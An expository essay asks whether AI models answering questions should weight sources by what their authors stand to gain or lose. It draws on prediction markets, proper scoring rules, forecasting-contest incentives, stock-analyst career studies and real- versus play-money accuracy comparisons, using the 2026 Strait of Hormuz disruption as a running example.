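# Should Language Models Weight Sources by the Incentives Their Authors Face?

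## What it means to weight a source by its incentives

A source is a person, an institution, or a market (through its price) that makes a claim. When sources disagree, anyone who relies on them has to decide how far each one should move their estimate, which is the source's weight. AI assistants now set such weights too, because they answer many questions by searching the web and combining what they find. One proposal for improving these weights is to consider incentives, giving more weight to sources that lose something by being wrong (traders in a betting market, insurers, regulators working from internal data) and less to commentators who lose little. The proposal draws on economists' arguments for betting on disputed claims, and on work in philosophy and psychology about whom to believe.

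The Iran war of 2026 nearly stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. Suppose a user had asked an assistant how likely traffic was to return to normal by the end of June. In late April, traders on the betting exchange Polymarket put the chance at 67%, and at 45% for the end of May, according to a CNBC report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Insurers had raised the price of covering a ship to about 5% of its value, or $5 million for a $100 million tanker, according to Bloomberg's *Shipping Insurance Costs to Cross Hormuz Soar After Ship Attacks* (2026). The rate before the war was 0.25%, an executive at the insurance broker Marsh told S&P Global. The official figure came from PortWatch, the International Monetary Fund's count of ships in transit, which Polymarket and its rival Kalshi both use to settle their bets. Econbrowser's *Strait of Hormuz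 Reopening Odds* predicted April 2027, though the economics blogger who wrote it was baffled by the swings in Kalshi's odds.

These figures date from different weeks, and they don't all answer the user's question. The premium prices the risk to a ship, and PortWatch counts ships that have already crossed. An assistant has to convert both into an answer to that question before it can weigh them. The market's forecast and the blogger's directly contradict each other. If the blogger's prediction amounts to a 5% chance of normal traffic by June, an assistant that gives the market a weight of 0.8 and the blogger 0.2 would answer 55%. With equal weights it would answer 36%.

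The blogger seems to have done better than the market. Econbrowser's *Crashing Expectations (for Hormuz Reopening by 9/1)* (2026) reported that by mid-July Kalshi's price for a reopening by 1 September had fallen to 6%. But one of the blog's readers pointed out that some of that fall was due to the passage of time, since the odds of anything happening by a fixed date shrink as the date approaches. And events with a 67% chance fail to happen one time in three, so a single miss is weak evidence against the market.

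### Where an assistant does the weighting

An assistant starts weighting sources before it reads any of them. It writes search queries, a search engine returns a ranked list, and the assistant opens some of the pages, which gives the rest a weight of zero. Google says that in its finance product, Gemini models run up to hundreds of searches at once, reason across the results and write an answer with citations.

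A search engine's ranking already contains a judgement about sources. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) describes the link-counting method behind Google Search, which ranks a page higher when many others link to it and gives more weight to links from important pages. Each link is an implicit vote for the page's worth. This roughly measures reputation, and it doesn't account for what the page's author stands to lose by being wrong.

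The assistant then has to combine the pages it opened into one answer. We can infer the blogger's weight only from how much the answer would have changed if the blogger had predicted something else, because the model usually writes the answer without anyone specifying a weight such as 0.2.

Business deals shape the first of these stages as well. *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that ChatGPT began to show Kalshi's odds for World Cup matches under a source label in July 2026. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket have also announced partnerships to put their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. To test legal safeguards in Texas, which bans betting on elections, Prem and Kshirsagar posed as a user in Austin who wanted the odds on the state's Senate race and a place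 to bet $100. Across five chatbots and 50 runs, 48 answers pointed the user to a prediction market. This suggests that assistants can now easily reach market prices. It doesn't show that they give those prices more weight than other sources, because the test was about legal safeguards and the user had asked for a place to bet.

### Two traditions behind the idea

The economists' version goes back at least to Robin Hanson. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that an academic career rewards a good story more than a correct one, because publications, grants and tenure depend on what insiders think today. He proposed letting people bet on disputed scientific questions and treating the going odds as the consensus. Hanson quotes an earlier challenge from about 1651, when established physicians kept chemical physicians out of the British schools. The chemical physicians offered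 to divide several hundred poor patients by lot, treat half of them, and bet 300 florins on which half would have fewer funerals.

The journal *Social Epistemology* published a later version, *Could gambling save science?* (1995). Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics eventually tried something close to its proposal, a market where people bet on which psychology papers would fail to replicate. Marginal Revolution (2015) traces that experiment to a conversation in a bar where someone brought up Hanson's paper.

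A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Say a contract pays $1 if the strait reopens by June, and it trades at 67 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 80% expects to make 13 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 50% sells. The price settles where buying and selling balance, which is why people read 67 cents as a probability of 67%.

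Hanson's favourite illustration is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at odds of 1 to 4, which would have implied at least a 20% chance that he was right. His opponents would have had to accept that number or bet money to lower it, rather than just ignore or ridicule him.

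Sperber and colleagues argue that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", meaning that they adjust their trust to the risk of being misinformed. Some of these mechanisms check whether a claim fits what the listener already believes, and others assess the source. A reliable informant must be competent, so that she has genuine information, and benevolent, so that she intends to share it with this audience. Sperber and colleagues consider motive the bigger problem, because other people are mistaken about as often as we are, but their interests rarely match ours exactly. In principle, then, trust should vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. That takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker.

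Children make both kinds of judgement early. Three-year-olds already seem to prefer informants who are benevolent and informants who have been accurate before.

The two traditions fit together imperfectly because they rely on different motives. A trader isn't benevolent towards the people who read the price, and may not know they exist. If the price is informative, that is a by-product of the trader's wish to make money. The economists' proposal therefore replaces Sperber's condition of benevolence with self-interest, and it works only if that self-interest favours accuracy.

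### Stake in accuracy and interest in persuading

A source has a *stake in accuracy* to the extent that it gains by being right or loses by being wrong. It has an *interest in persuading* to the extent that it gains when others believe its claim, whether or not the claim is true. In everyday speech, people describe both as "having money riding on it", but the first is a reason to give the source more weight and the second is a reason to give it less.

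People seem to understand this intuitively. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes two experiments with 626 and 555 American participants. In one scenario, a stranger, neighbour, close friend or romantic partner recommends a credit card and receives a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signs up. The bonus rewards only persuasion, since it doesn't depend on how good the card is. Participants believed the recommendation less as the bonus grew, though they discounted it less when they thought the adviser cared about them. When the adviser and participant shared the pay-off, larger incentives *increased* trust. The experiments measured trust, so they don't show whether advisers with shared pay-offs actually give better advice.

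The same source can have a stake in accuracy and a stake in persuading, either at once or one after the other. Hanson imagines a laboratory that suspects a betting market has the mass of the neutrino wrong. Traders put the chance of a high mass at 4%. The lab runs an experiment, finds the chance is at most 0.1%, and quietly bets against a high mass, which moves the price to 2.5%. So far it has a stake in accuracy. Then it publishes, does its best to convince everyone, and starts selling once the price has dropped to 0.7%, making $400,000 on the information. During this publicity campaign, the lab has a strong stake in persuading. The experiment in Hanson's story is sound, but a lab with a flawed one would profit just as well if it sold before anyone noticed.

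### Competence, track record and reputation

Neither kind of stake shows how much the source knows. *Competence* is knowledge of the matter, apart from motive. A *track record* is how well the source's earlier claims matched what happened. *Reputation* is what other people think of the source. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with a substantial body of true beliefs in a field and the ability to answer new questions in it, and a "reputational expert" as someone widely believed to be an expert.

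A source's incentives are distinct from its competence and its track record. An honest but incompetent person who bets his savings on a hunch has a large stake in being right. Sperber gives the reverse example of Joan, who is generally trustworthy about Japanese prints but less so when she is selling one. She still knows the subject, but her interest in persuading the buyer makes her advice less reliable. Similarly, a trader placing a first bet has money at risk but no track record, while a fund manager with years of good calls may be promoting a stock that she wants to sell.

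Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles, had a stake in his forecasts but no reputation. According to Hanson, he made some 25 bets a month against the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the British weather service, and won 80% of them over six months. Academic meteorologists still ignored him. Hanson thinks Corbyn had earned a hearing, which seems fair, but the record doesn't establish that his forecasts were better overall, because he could choose which bets to make while a weather service has to forecast every day.

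### How to score a forecast

A track record needs a scoring method. For probabilities, the simplest check is *calibration*, or how closely the stated chances match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Between 1949 and 2025, a major hurricane made landfall in Hawaii once, or 1.3% a year. A forecaster who repeated "1.3%" every year would have been perfectly calibrated over that period but useless in a year with a storm offshore. When Hurricane Lowell was about 450 miles south of Hilo in 2026, traders on the ForecastEx market put the chance of such a landfall that year at close to 5%, according to Interactive Brokers.

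The *Brier score* also rewards telling one case from another. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

A lower score is better. Suppose Polymarket's contracts for May and June both settled as "no", which the later prices suggest. The squared gaps are 0.45² = 0.20 and 0.67² = 0.45, which average to a score of 0.33. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% both times would have scored 0.25, and someone who answered 10% both times would have scored 0.01. But two deadlines for the same strait are hardly more than one observation, and luck averages out only over many questions.

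The questions also have to be the same ones. Our lazy hurricane forecaster scores about 0.013 over those 77 years, far better than Polymarket on Hormuz, because quiet years in Hawaii are easy to predict. (The Brier score has another useful property: it is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they really believe.)

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for weighting sources by their incentives has four premises:

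1. Other things equal, a source that loses by being wrong is more accurate.
2. A reader can find out what a source stands to gain or lose.
3. This adds something to what evidence, competence and track record already show.
4. A language model can be made to use it and become more accurate.

If all four hold, an assistant should give more weight to sources with a stake in accuracy. The argument fails for any kind of question where even one of them does not hold.

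The condition "other things equal" is hard to meet. Polymarket's traders differ from a blogger in what they lose by being wrong, but also in how many they are, what they know and how quickly they can revise. If markets are more accurate than bloggers, the money at stake might explain little of the difference.

Knowing a source's profession isn't enough to tell what the source stands to gain. Bloomberg's figure for war-risk cover came from people in the insurance market who asked for anonymity, so a reader can't tell whether they were buying or selling cover. Traders on an exchange are mostly unknown to the reader too. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero (2016) asks what listeners should do when they don't know which experts have biases or conflicting interests, and suspects that they are usually in this position.

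The third premise is the easiest to overlook. Goldman counts interests and biases as one of five kinds of evidence that help a novice choose between rival experts. The others are the arguments each expert makes, how many other experts agree, what qualified judges think of each expert, and track records. When one person has several hundred scored forecasts, the score already reflects most of the effect of their incentives on their accuracy, so considering motives as well risks counting that effect twice. Incentives should matter more when the record is short, as with a new kind of war, or when the source's pay has changed since it built the record.

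The last premise claims that a model will change its answer when it learns what a source has at stake, and that the new answer will be closer to the truth. A model could easily do the first without the second. If it learned to trust any page whose author mentions a bet, authors who wanted to persuade it would start mentioning bets.

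## How rewards change what a forecaster reports

The first premise is that a source is more accurate when it loses something by being wrong. The prospect of loss could improve accuracy in four ways. It could make the source more candid about what it believes. It could make the source put more effort into finding out the truth. It could affect who speaks, because people who know little have a reason to keep quiet when mistakes cost money. And when many opinions are combined into one number, such as a market price, it could give more weight to people who know more, since they bet more and habitual losers run out of money.

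Candour matters most, because the other three do a listener little good if the source then slants what it knows. Economic theory is also clearest on candour, but it supports the premise less than one might expect. Several schemes that appear to reward accuracy encourage a forecaster to report something she doesn't believe.

### A penalty that makes honesty pay

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p. She reports q, and later pays a penalty of k(q − x)², where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The number k is her stake in accuracy. Her expected penalty is

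k[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = k[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

She controls only q, so she does best by reporting q = p, which makes (q − p)² zero. If she believes the probability is 60%, her expected penalty is 0.24k when she reports 60% and 0.28k when she reports 80%.

This is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule: it is the same penalty with k = 1, averaged over questions. Honesty is best for any positive k, whether a cent or a million dollars. (This assumes that she cares only about her average winnings. A risk-averse forecaster would shade towards 50% to avoid the largest penalties, and experimenters get around that by paying in chances to win a fixed prize.)

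The size of k does affect how much effort she makes. The term p(1 − p) is what her ignorance costs her, so a phone call that settled the question would save her 0.24k, which is 24 cents when k is $1 and $240 when k is $1,000. A tiny stake is therefore enough to make her report honestly, as long as she has no competing incentive, but it won't get anyone to make the call.

The same term also affects who chooses to forecast. Suppose a client offers $10 for a forecast, minus $100 times the squared error. Someone with no idea, who would answer 50%, expects to lose $15, so he declines. Someone who is 95% sure expects to keep $5.25, and so does someone whose 95% confidence is unjustified. The offer therefore selects for confidence, which helps only if confident people tend to know more, or once the overconfident have lost enough money to give up.

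### Adding a payment for a high number

Now suppose that someone also pays her for a high number, as a brokerage might if optimistic forecasts bring in customers. Her payoff becomes −k(q − x)² + bq, where b measures her interest in persuading. Its expected value is

−k(q − p)² − kp(1 − p) + bq

Raising q a little changes this at the rate −2k(q − p) + b. Setting that rate to zero gives her best report:

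q = p + b/(2k)

If the formula gives more than 1, she reports 1. With p = 0.60 and b = 0.2, she reports 0.70 when k = 1 and 0.62 when k = 5. When k = 1, raising her report from 0.60 to 0.70 lowers her accuracy score by 0.01 and adds 0.02 to her side payment.

A larger penalty shrinks the slant but never removes it. This is because a small slant away from the honest report adds almost nothing to the penalty but immediately earns a side payment.

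What matters for candour is therefore the stake in accuracy *relative to* the interest in persuading. A bank with k = $1 million and b = $200,000 shades its report exactly as much as a blogger with k = $1 and b = 20 cents. Hearing that a source "has a lot riding on this" tells a listener very little about its candour without some idea of the other number. (A listener who knew both could subtract the slant.)

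*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) derives a similar shift from a richer model, in which the market rewards forecasters for optimism. Better-informed forecasters slant their reports more in this model, so competence does not prevent slanting. The paper also cites some contrary evidence that personal reputation restrains analysts who have conflicts of interest.

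### Prizes for the best forecast

A reward for accuracy can distort reports even without a side payment. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) traces proper scoring rules to meteorologists in the 1950s but says that payments based on them are rare outside laboratories. Most organisations that want forecasts instead run competitions and give prizes only to the top-ranked forecasters.

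Suppose a contest on a single yes-or-no question pays $100 to whoever comes closest. Nine contestants have submitted reports that range from 50% to 70%. The tenth thinks the probability is 60%. If she reports 60%, she cannot win, because the contestant at 70% beats her if the event happens and the one at 50% beats her if it doesn't. If she reports 71%, she wins if the event happens, which she believes has a 60% chance. The others can reason the same way, so the reports move towards 0% and 100%.

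*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best forecaster can still gain by misreporting, however many events the contest covers. Forecasting researchers had long assumed that this incentive would disappear over many events. With many events, though, she misreports in the opposite direction, stating more moderate beliefs than she holds because that raises her chance of finishing first. The paper also found a more reassuring case, in which two contestants will be roughly truthful if they are unsure enough about how good the opponent is and how the events will turn out.

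Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, study contests to forecast a number, such as economic growth, with very many contestants. Suppose the consensus forecast is 2%, and one forecaster's private evidence points to 4%. If each has a typical error of one percentage point, they deserve equal weight, and her honest forecast is 3%. But she does better in the contest by reporting a higher number. Most of her rivals are bunched nearer the consensus, so moving slightly above 3% immediately reduces the number of people she would share the prize with, while hardly reducing her chance of being right. When everyone reasons this way, each forecaster puts a weight of 0.62 on private evidence instead of 0.50, and she reports 3.24%.

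Professional forecasters seem to exaggerate. Marinovic and colleagues analysed 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that *Business Week* collected from 1972 to 2004. They estimated that forecasters gave their private information a weight of 0.27, while honest forecasters with equally good information would have given it 0.13.

It is less clear that competition for attention is the reason. Forecasters who simply overrated their own information would produce the same pattern, as Marinovic and colleagues concede. They also found that forecasts were even more spread out in an anonymous survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, where a bold forecast that turns out to be right earns nobody publicity. This counts against the contest explanation, although forecasters may just send the survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication.

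### Wanting to look well informed

Many forecasters care more about their reputation than about winning a prize. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that concern for reputation does not necessarily keep forecasters honest, even though the honest forecast has the smallest expected error.

In the earlier example, the consensus was 2%, the forecaster's private evidence pointed to 4%, and her honest forecast was 3%. If she reports 3% and her audience takes her at her word, it can infer that her evidence pointed to 4%. But she expects growth of about 3%, so she expects the audience to conclude afterwards that her evidence was off by a percentage point. She would look better informed if the audience thought her evidence had pointed to 3%, so she reports 2.5%.

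An audience that recognizes this shading will correct for it, which gives her a reason to shade her report again. Her report can't reveal exactly what she knows in any stable outcome, but a coarse report, such as "above the consensus" or "below" it, can be stable. In this example, "above" would justify an estimate of 2.56%, and she would say "above" whether her evidence pointed to 2.1% or to 4%. An audience that knows the rules of a contest can undo the exaggeration, but it can't recover the information a coarse report leaves out.

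Ottaviani and Sørensen make two assumptions that matter a great deal here. The first is that the forecaster doesn't know how talented she is. If she does know, she has a reason to be bold, because strong information more often leads away from the consensus. The second is that the audience forms its opinion of her afterwards, using everything it has seen. If the audience instead commits in advance to judging her by the size of her error, she again does best by reporting honestly. A columnist's readers make no such commitment, but a prediction-market contract works in a similar way, since it pays according to the outcome whatever anyone thinks of the trader's talent.

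These distortions also look different when a listener combines several forecasters. The formulas in Ottaviani and Sørensen give the following results for our example, if each forecaster's evidence is independent of the others':

| What the forecaster is rewarded for | Weight on private evidence | Her report | Average squared error, one forecaster | Average squared error, mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
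| Small error, under a fixed rule | 0.50 | 3.00% | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Winning a large contest | 0.62 | 3.24% | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Looking well informed to a trusting audience | 0.25 | 2.50% | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The contest makes each forecaster slightly less accurate but their average considerably more accurate, so an incentive that is bad for someone who relies on one expert can be good for someone who averages many. Each honest forecaster gives half the weight to the consensus and half to their own evidence. A simple average of nine such forecasts has the same split, even though the nine independent pieces of evidence should together get a weight of 0.9. Exaggerating differences from the consensus partly corrects this. Shading towards the consensus makes it worse, and adding more forecasters barely helps.

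### A laboratory test of reputation

Outside the laboratory, researchers find it hard to tell whether forecasters are distorting their forecasts, because they can't see what the forecasters privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, avoided this problem by running an experiment with coloured balls. Each ball has a visible shell and a hidden core, whose colour players want to predict. The ball comes from one of two urns with equal probability. The shell and core always match in the informative urn, while in the other urn the shell's colour gives no clue to the core's.

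A reporter sees the shell and reports blue or orange. An evaluator then sees the report and the core, and estimates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earns more when this estimate is higher, and so has a financial incentive to seem well informed.

Meloso and colleagues varied how predictable the core's color was. When six cores in ten are blue, a reporter who sees an orange shell should put the chance of an orange core at 67%, and reporting honestly can be in the reporter's interest. When eight in ten are blue, a core with an orange shell is still more likely to be blue (57%), so a reporter who wants to look informed should say "blue".

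The main game had 94 participants. After some practice, reporters chose to be honest 49% of the time in the less predictable setting and 37% in the more predictable one. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but misreporting was slightly more common than honesty even in the less predictable setting, where honesty could have been rewarded. In a separate treatment, a computer that treated every report as honest replaced the human evaluators. Honesty rose to about 66% in the less predictable setting and hardly changed in the other. Honest reporting seems to require both a sufficiently uncertain question and an audience that trusts the reporter.

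The human evaluators did not account well for any of this. They should have read less into a wrong report of "blue" in the more predictable setting, because reporters there were more often hiding what they saw. After such a report, the evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, while someone who knew how the reporters actually behaved would have put it at 44%.

In Bocconi University's *Why Pundits Can Be Unreliable*, Ottaviani says firms should trust experts more when the question is uncertain. That is a large extrapolation from a game with two possible reports, in which players could misreport in only one direction. Nunnari says firms should tie their evaluation of experts to how accurate they turn out to be, which is well supported by the theory.

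Judging people by their accuracy is also limited because an audience can punish only the falsehoods it can detect. In a market experiment by the economist Marie Claire Villeval and colleagues, people who could build a reputation switched from lies that others could expose to lies they could plausibly deny. Similarly, a pundit who writes that a crisis "could well" come can plausibly deny having been wrong if it doesn't.

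### What stock analysts gain by accuracy and by optimism

Stock analysts publish numerical forecasts of company earnings, which anyone can check when the company reports. Their employers earn commissions when clients trade, and fees when companies hire them to sell new shares. In the notation above, both k and b are probably positive, and the question is how large each is.

In *Analyzing the Analysts*, Hong and Kubik (2003) estimated this from the careers of roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They couldn't see salaries, so they tracked moves between the ten most prestigious houses and the rest. They scored each analyst's accuracy over three years against others who covered the same companies. They measured optimism by how often an analyst's forecast was above the average of the others.

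Accuracy did help analysts' careers. Among analysts with at least three years' experience, about 2.7% of those at lesser houses moved up in a given year, and about 7.8% of those at top houses moved down. The most accurate tenth were 41% more likely than other analysts to move up, and the least accurate tenth were 62% more likely to move down. This gives some support to the selection route, because the job market moved better forecasters to houses where more people would hear them.

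But the job market that selects for accuracy also selects for optimism. Among equally accurate analysts, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. The estimates are too imprecise to show that optimism helps twice as much as accuracy, but its effect clearly isn't minor.

The balance between accuracy and optimism shifted with the employer's interests. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own brokerage had underwritten, accuracy mattered less for avoiding a move down and optimism mattered more, although the statistical evidence for both is fairly weak. Accuracy also mattered less during the stock boom of the late 1990s. Being in the least accurate tenth raised an analyst's yearly chance of moving down by 8.1 percentage points up to 1995, but by only 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000. Hong and Kubik recall press accounts of Merrill Lynch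 in those years, when Henry Blodget took over from Jonathan Cohen. Cohen had valued technology companies with traditional models, while Blodget was readier to accept managers' projections.

Hong and Kubik measured what the job market rewards. They didn't show that analysts change their forecasts in response, since the optimists who got ahead may have believed their own forecasts. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, come closer to showing this. Analysts who cover banks are unusual because some of the companies they write about could hire them. Horton and colleagues studied 228 such analysts, none of them at a top firm, from 1999 to 2006. They compared each analyst's forecasts for companies that employ stock analysts with the same analyst's forecasts for companies that don't.

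The analysts' first forecast of the year was 9% more optimistic for a possible employer than for other companies, measured against the typical bias of analysts at top houses. Their last forecast was 22.6% more pessimistic. This makes sense if they were trying to please the company's managers, who like high expectations early in the year but want a target they can beat when the results come out. Because the same incentive can push forecasts up or down within a year, a reader who assumed that analysts always lean towards optimism could correct the last forecast in the wrong direction.

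Horton and colleagues used the 2003 Global Settlement as a further test, because it made ten large banks pay nearly $1.4 billion and separate their research from their investment banking. The separation should have weakened one reason for slanting forecasts, but the slant towards possible employers grew. First forecasts became 16.8% more optimistic than before the settlement, and last forecasts became 15.5% more pessimistic. Horton and colleagues think this happened because banks had also cut their research budgets by more than 40% from their 2000 level, which gave analysts more reason to worry about their next job and so to please possible employers.

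The slant also seems to have helped the analysts' careers. Among 468 analysts who changed employers, those whose last forecasts for possible employers were more pessimistic were more likely to move to a more prestigious one. Pessimism about other companies made no such difference. Some of these results are only marginally significant, and the amounts are small. Horton and colleagues put the gap at four cents on the dollar even in a matched comparison where it reached 79% in the last forecast.

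The slanted forecasts weren't necessarily less accurate. On one of two measures, the analysts' first forecasts for possible employers were more accurate than their first forecasts for other companies, and on the other measure there was no clear difference. Perhaps analysts work harder on a company that might hire them. If so, the same incentive made them less candid but also made them work harder, and a listener who discounted these forecasts only because of the motive could end up further from the truth.

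## Whether money at stake makes forecasts more accurate

Bank analysts slanted their forecasts about possible employers, but they may also have worked harder on those forecasts. We can't determine from theory which effect is larger. We can test the first premise more directly by comparing the accuracy of two groups that forecast the same events, only one of which can lose money.

One test is to compare real-money prediction markets with play-money ones, where traders can't lose real money, though the best may win prizes. If the risk of loss makes people more accurate, real-money prices should be more accurate than play-money prices.

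### A football season with and without money

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared real-money and play-money prices for 208 American professional football games in 2003. The real-money prices came from TradeSports, an Irish betting exchange aimed at Americans, and the play-money prices from NewsFutures, a free site. NewsFutures gave each new trader a small allowance of play money and topped up anyone who ran low. Its richest players could bid for a few prizes each month, worth a few hundred dollars. A program recorded the last price on each site before noon on the day of the game.

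The error on each game is the probability the market gave to the losing team. It averaged 0.439 on TradeSports, which used real money, and 0.436 on NewsFutures, which used play money. Their Brier scores were 0.219 and 0.218, respectively. Both markets also competed in an online contest against 1,947 people, and after 14 weeks NewsFutures was 11th and TradeSports 12th.

A tie could mean that money makes no difference, or that the test was too weak to detect a difference. The published standard error for the gap between the two markets is 0.016, which is large enough that either market could have had a real advantage. But that figure seems to have been calculated as if the markets were unrelated samples, when they priced the same games and mostly agreed. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also compared the markets game by game, and the result of that test implies a standard error of only 0.003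 or 0.004. On that basis, TradeSports is unlikely to have been better by more than about 0.004.

That difference is small, but so are all the differences in football. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.5. The contestants' average forecast had an error of 0.443, and the better market improved on that by only 0.007. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* argues that sport is designed to resist prediction, so even large gains in skill look small there.

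Football also leaves little room for real stakes to improve forecasts, as Servan-Schreiber and colleagues acknowledge. Journalists scrutinise the teams every day, and large betting markets already reward people for finding out more. A NewsFutures trader could look up the bookmakers' odds and benefit from research that other people had done for money. Prices on the two sites differed by 3.4 percentage points on average, which suggests that traders weren't simply copying those odds, but they could have used them as a starting point. The tie shows that play money can match real money on a subject where people already bet plenty of real money, but not how well it would do without those bets.

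Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to do research, but it also lets rich traders move the price even if they inherited their money rather than earning it through good forecasts. On NewsFutures, which used play money, traders could only get rich by forecasting well, and some had built up 20,000 times their initial allowance. People with good track records therefore had more influence on the price. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

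### Outside sport

Two other studies found an advantage for real money. *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate on non-sports events. We would expect this if money matters most where fewer people have already done the research.

*Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) compared real-money and play-money contracts on a single exchange, iPredict, which removes many of the differences between websites. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play money was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance. When the comparison was limited to contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate.

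Play-money traders can have a better overall score than real-money traders despite being less accurate on both easy and hard questions, if more of their questions are easy. Suppose real-money traders have a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.10 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones, while play-money traders score 0.12 and 0.22. If four in five real-money contracts are hard and four in five play-money contracts are easy, the overall scores are 0.18 for real money and 0.14 for play money.

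The matched comparison is the best evidence here that money helps, but it has two weaknesses. All the trades in one contract share a single outcome, so 44,169 trades amount to far fewer independent tests. Traders also chose which kind of contract to buy, so the real-money traders may have known more. Someone who only wants to know which price to trust can ignore this second weakness, but it matters when applying the result to a blogger who places a bet, because the bet may not make the blogger better informed.

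### Markets against scored polls

A prediction poll asks people for probabilities, scores each person's answers, and combines everyone's answers into one forecast. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to a prediction market or to polls. The participants forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. The researchers ranked traders by their earnings and poll forecasters by their Brier scores. Neither group bet its own money, so the experiment compares ways of scoring and combining forecasts.

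The market beat the simple average of the polls in both seasons. But polls of forecasters who worked in teams beat the market when the researchers combined their answers with a statistical formula. The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then adjusted the result for calibration. The team polls' advantage was clearest in the early stages of long-running questions.

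The adjustment helps because a simple average stays too close to the consensus, as it did with the nine forecasters of economic growth. A formula can move the average further from the consensus. In a market, traders who notice that the price is not extreme enough can make the same correction by betting against it.

So a market can be more accurate than a crowd's raw average but less accurate than the same kind of crowd once its answers are combined well. Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* quotes Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, on the theory that markets should "always win" because they are the most efficient way to combine what a crowd knows. The experiment is evidence against that theory, at least for markets without real money.

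Who takes part seems to matter more than whether they forecast through a market or a poll. The same research programme, the Good Judgment Project, picked out the most accurate 2% of its forecasters each season and called them superforecasters. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared these small groups with ordinary crowds about three times as large. The small groups did better in both markets and polls, and their advantage was much larger than any difference between markets and polls, which were statistically tied.

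Markets and polls were also equally good at identifying top forecasters. People who qualified through their market earnings did about as well in a scored poll the next season as those who qualified through a poll. Lower down the rankings, though, market earnings were less consistent from one season to the next than Brier scores were. Profit is a noisier track record than a score because a single large bet can make up much of a trader's profit.

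Results from the markets that grew out of Hanson's proposal to bet on science are consistent with this. *Predicting replicability* combines four projects in which people forecast whether 103 published findings would replicate. The market price was on the right side of 50% for 75 findings, and the average survey answer was right for 68. That gap of seven percentage points could be due to chance. With only 103 findings, the gap would have had to be about 13 points to be statistically significant, so markets may still have a modest advantage.

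### What a million questions can show

The largest study, by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. It covers about a million questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, which use real money; Manifold, which uses play money; and Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without betting. According to the summary quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time across platforms, though there were systematic errors in some important areas. An earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, drew the bolder conclusion that the future may be knowable earlier and more broadly than people often assume.

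The result suggests that forecasts can be well calibrated without real money. It doesn't show which platform is most accurate, because calibration is only one part of accuracy. For example, the forecaster who gave Hawaii 1.3% every year was perfectly calibrated.

We can separate the parts by putting forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let *p* be the probability for a group, *f* how often the events in that group happened, and *b* how often events happened overall. Then

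Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and higher resolution lowers the score. The last term depends only on the questions.

Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, gives the example of a sports market that prices every team at 50%. Half of all teams win, so the market has no calibration error, but it also has no resolution, and its Brier score is 0.25. If a forecaster instead gives half of the teams 90% and the other half 10%, and the favourites win 80% of the time, she is overconfident. Her calibration error adds 0.01 to the 0.25, but her resolution subtracts 0.09, so her Brier score is 0.17. She is considerably more accurate than the market despite being worse calibrated.

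This problem also occurs in practice. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, looked at the prices of 347,373 Kalshi contracts halfway through their lives. For 88% of them, the price was between 45% and 50%. Those events happened 45.8% of the time, so the prices were well calibrated but little more informative than a coin toss.

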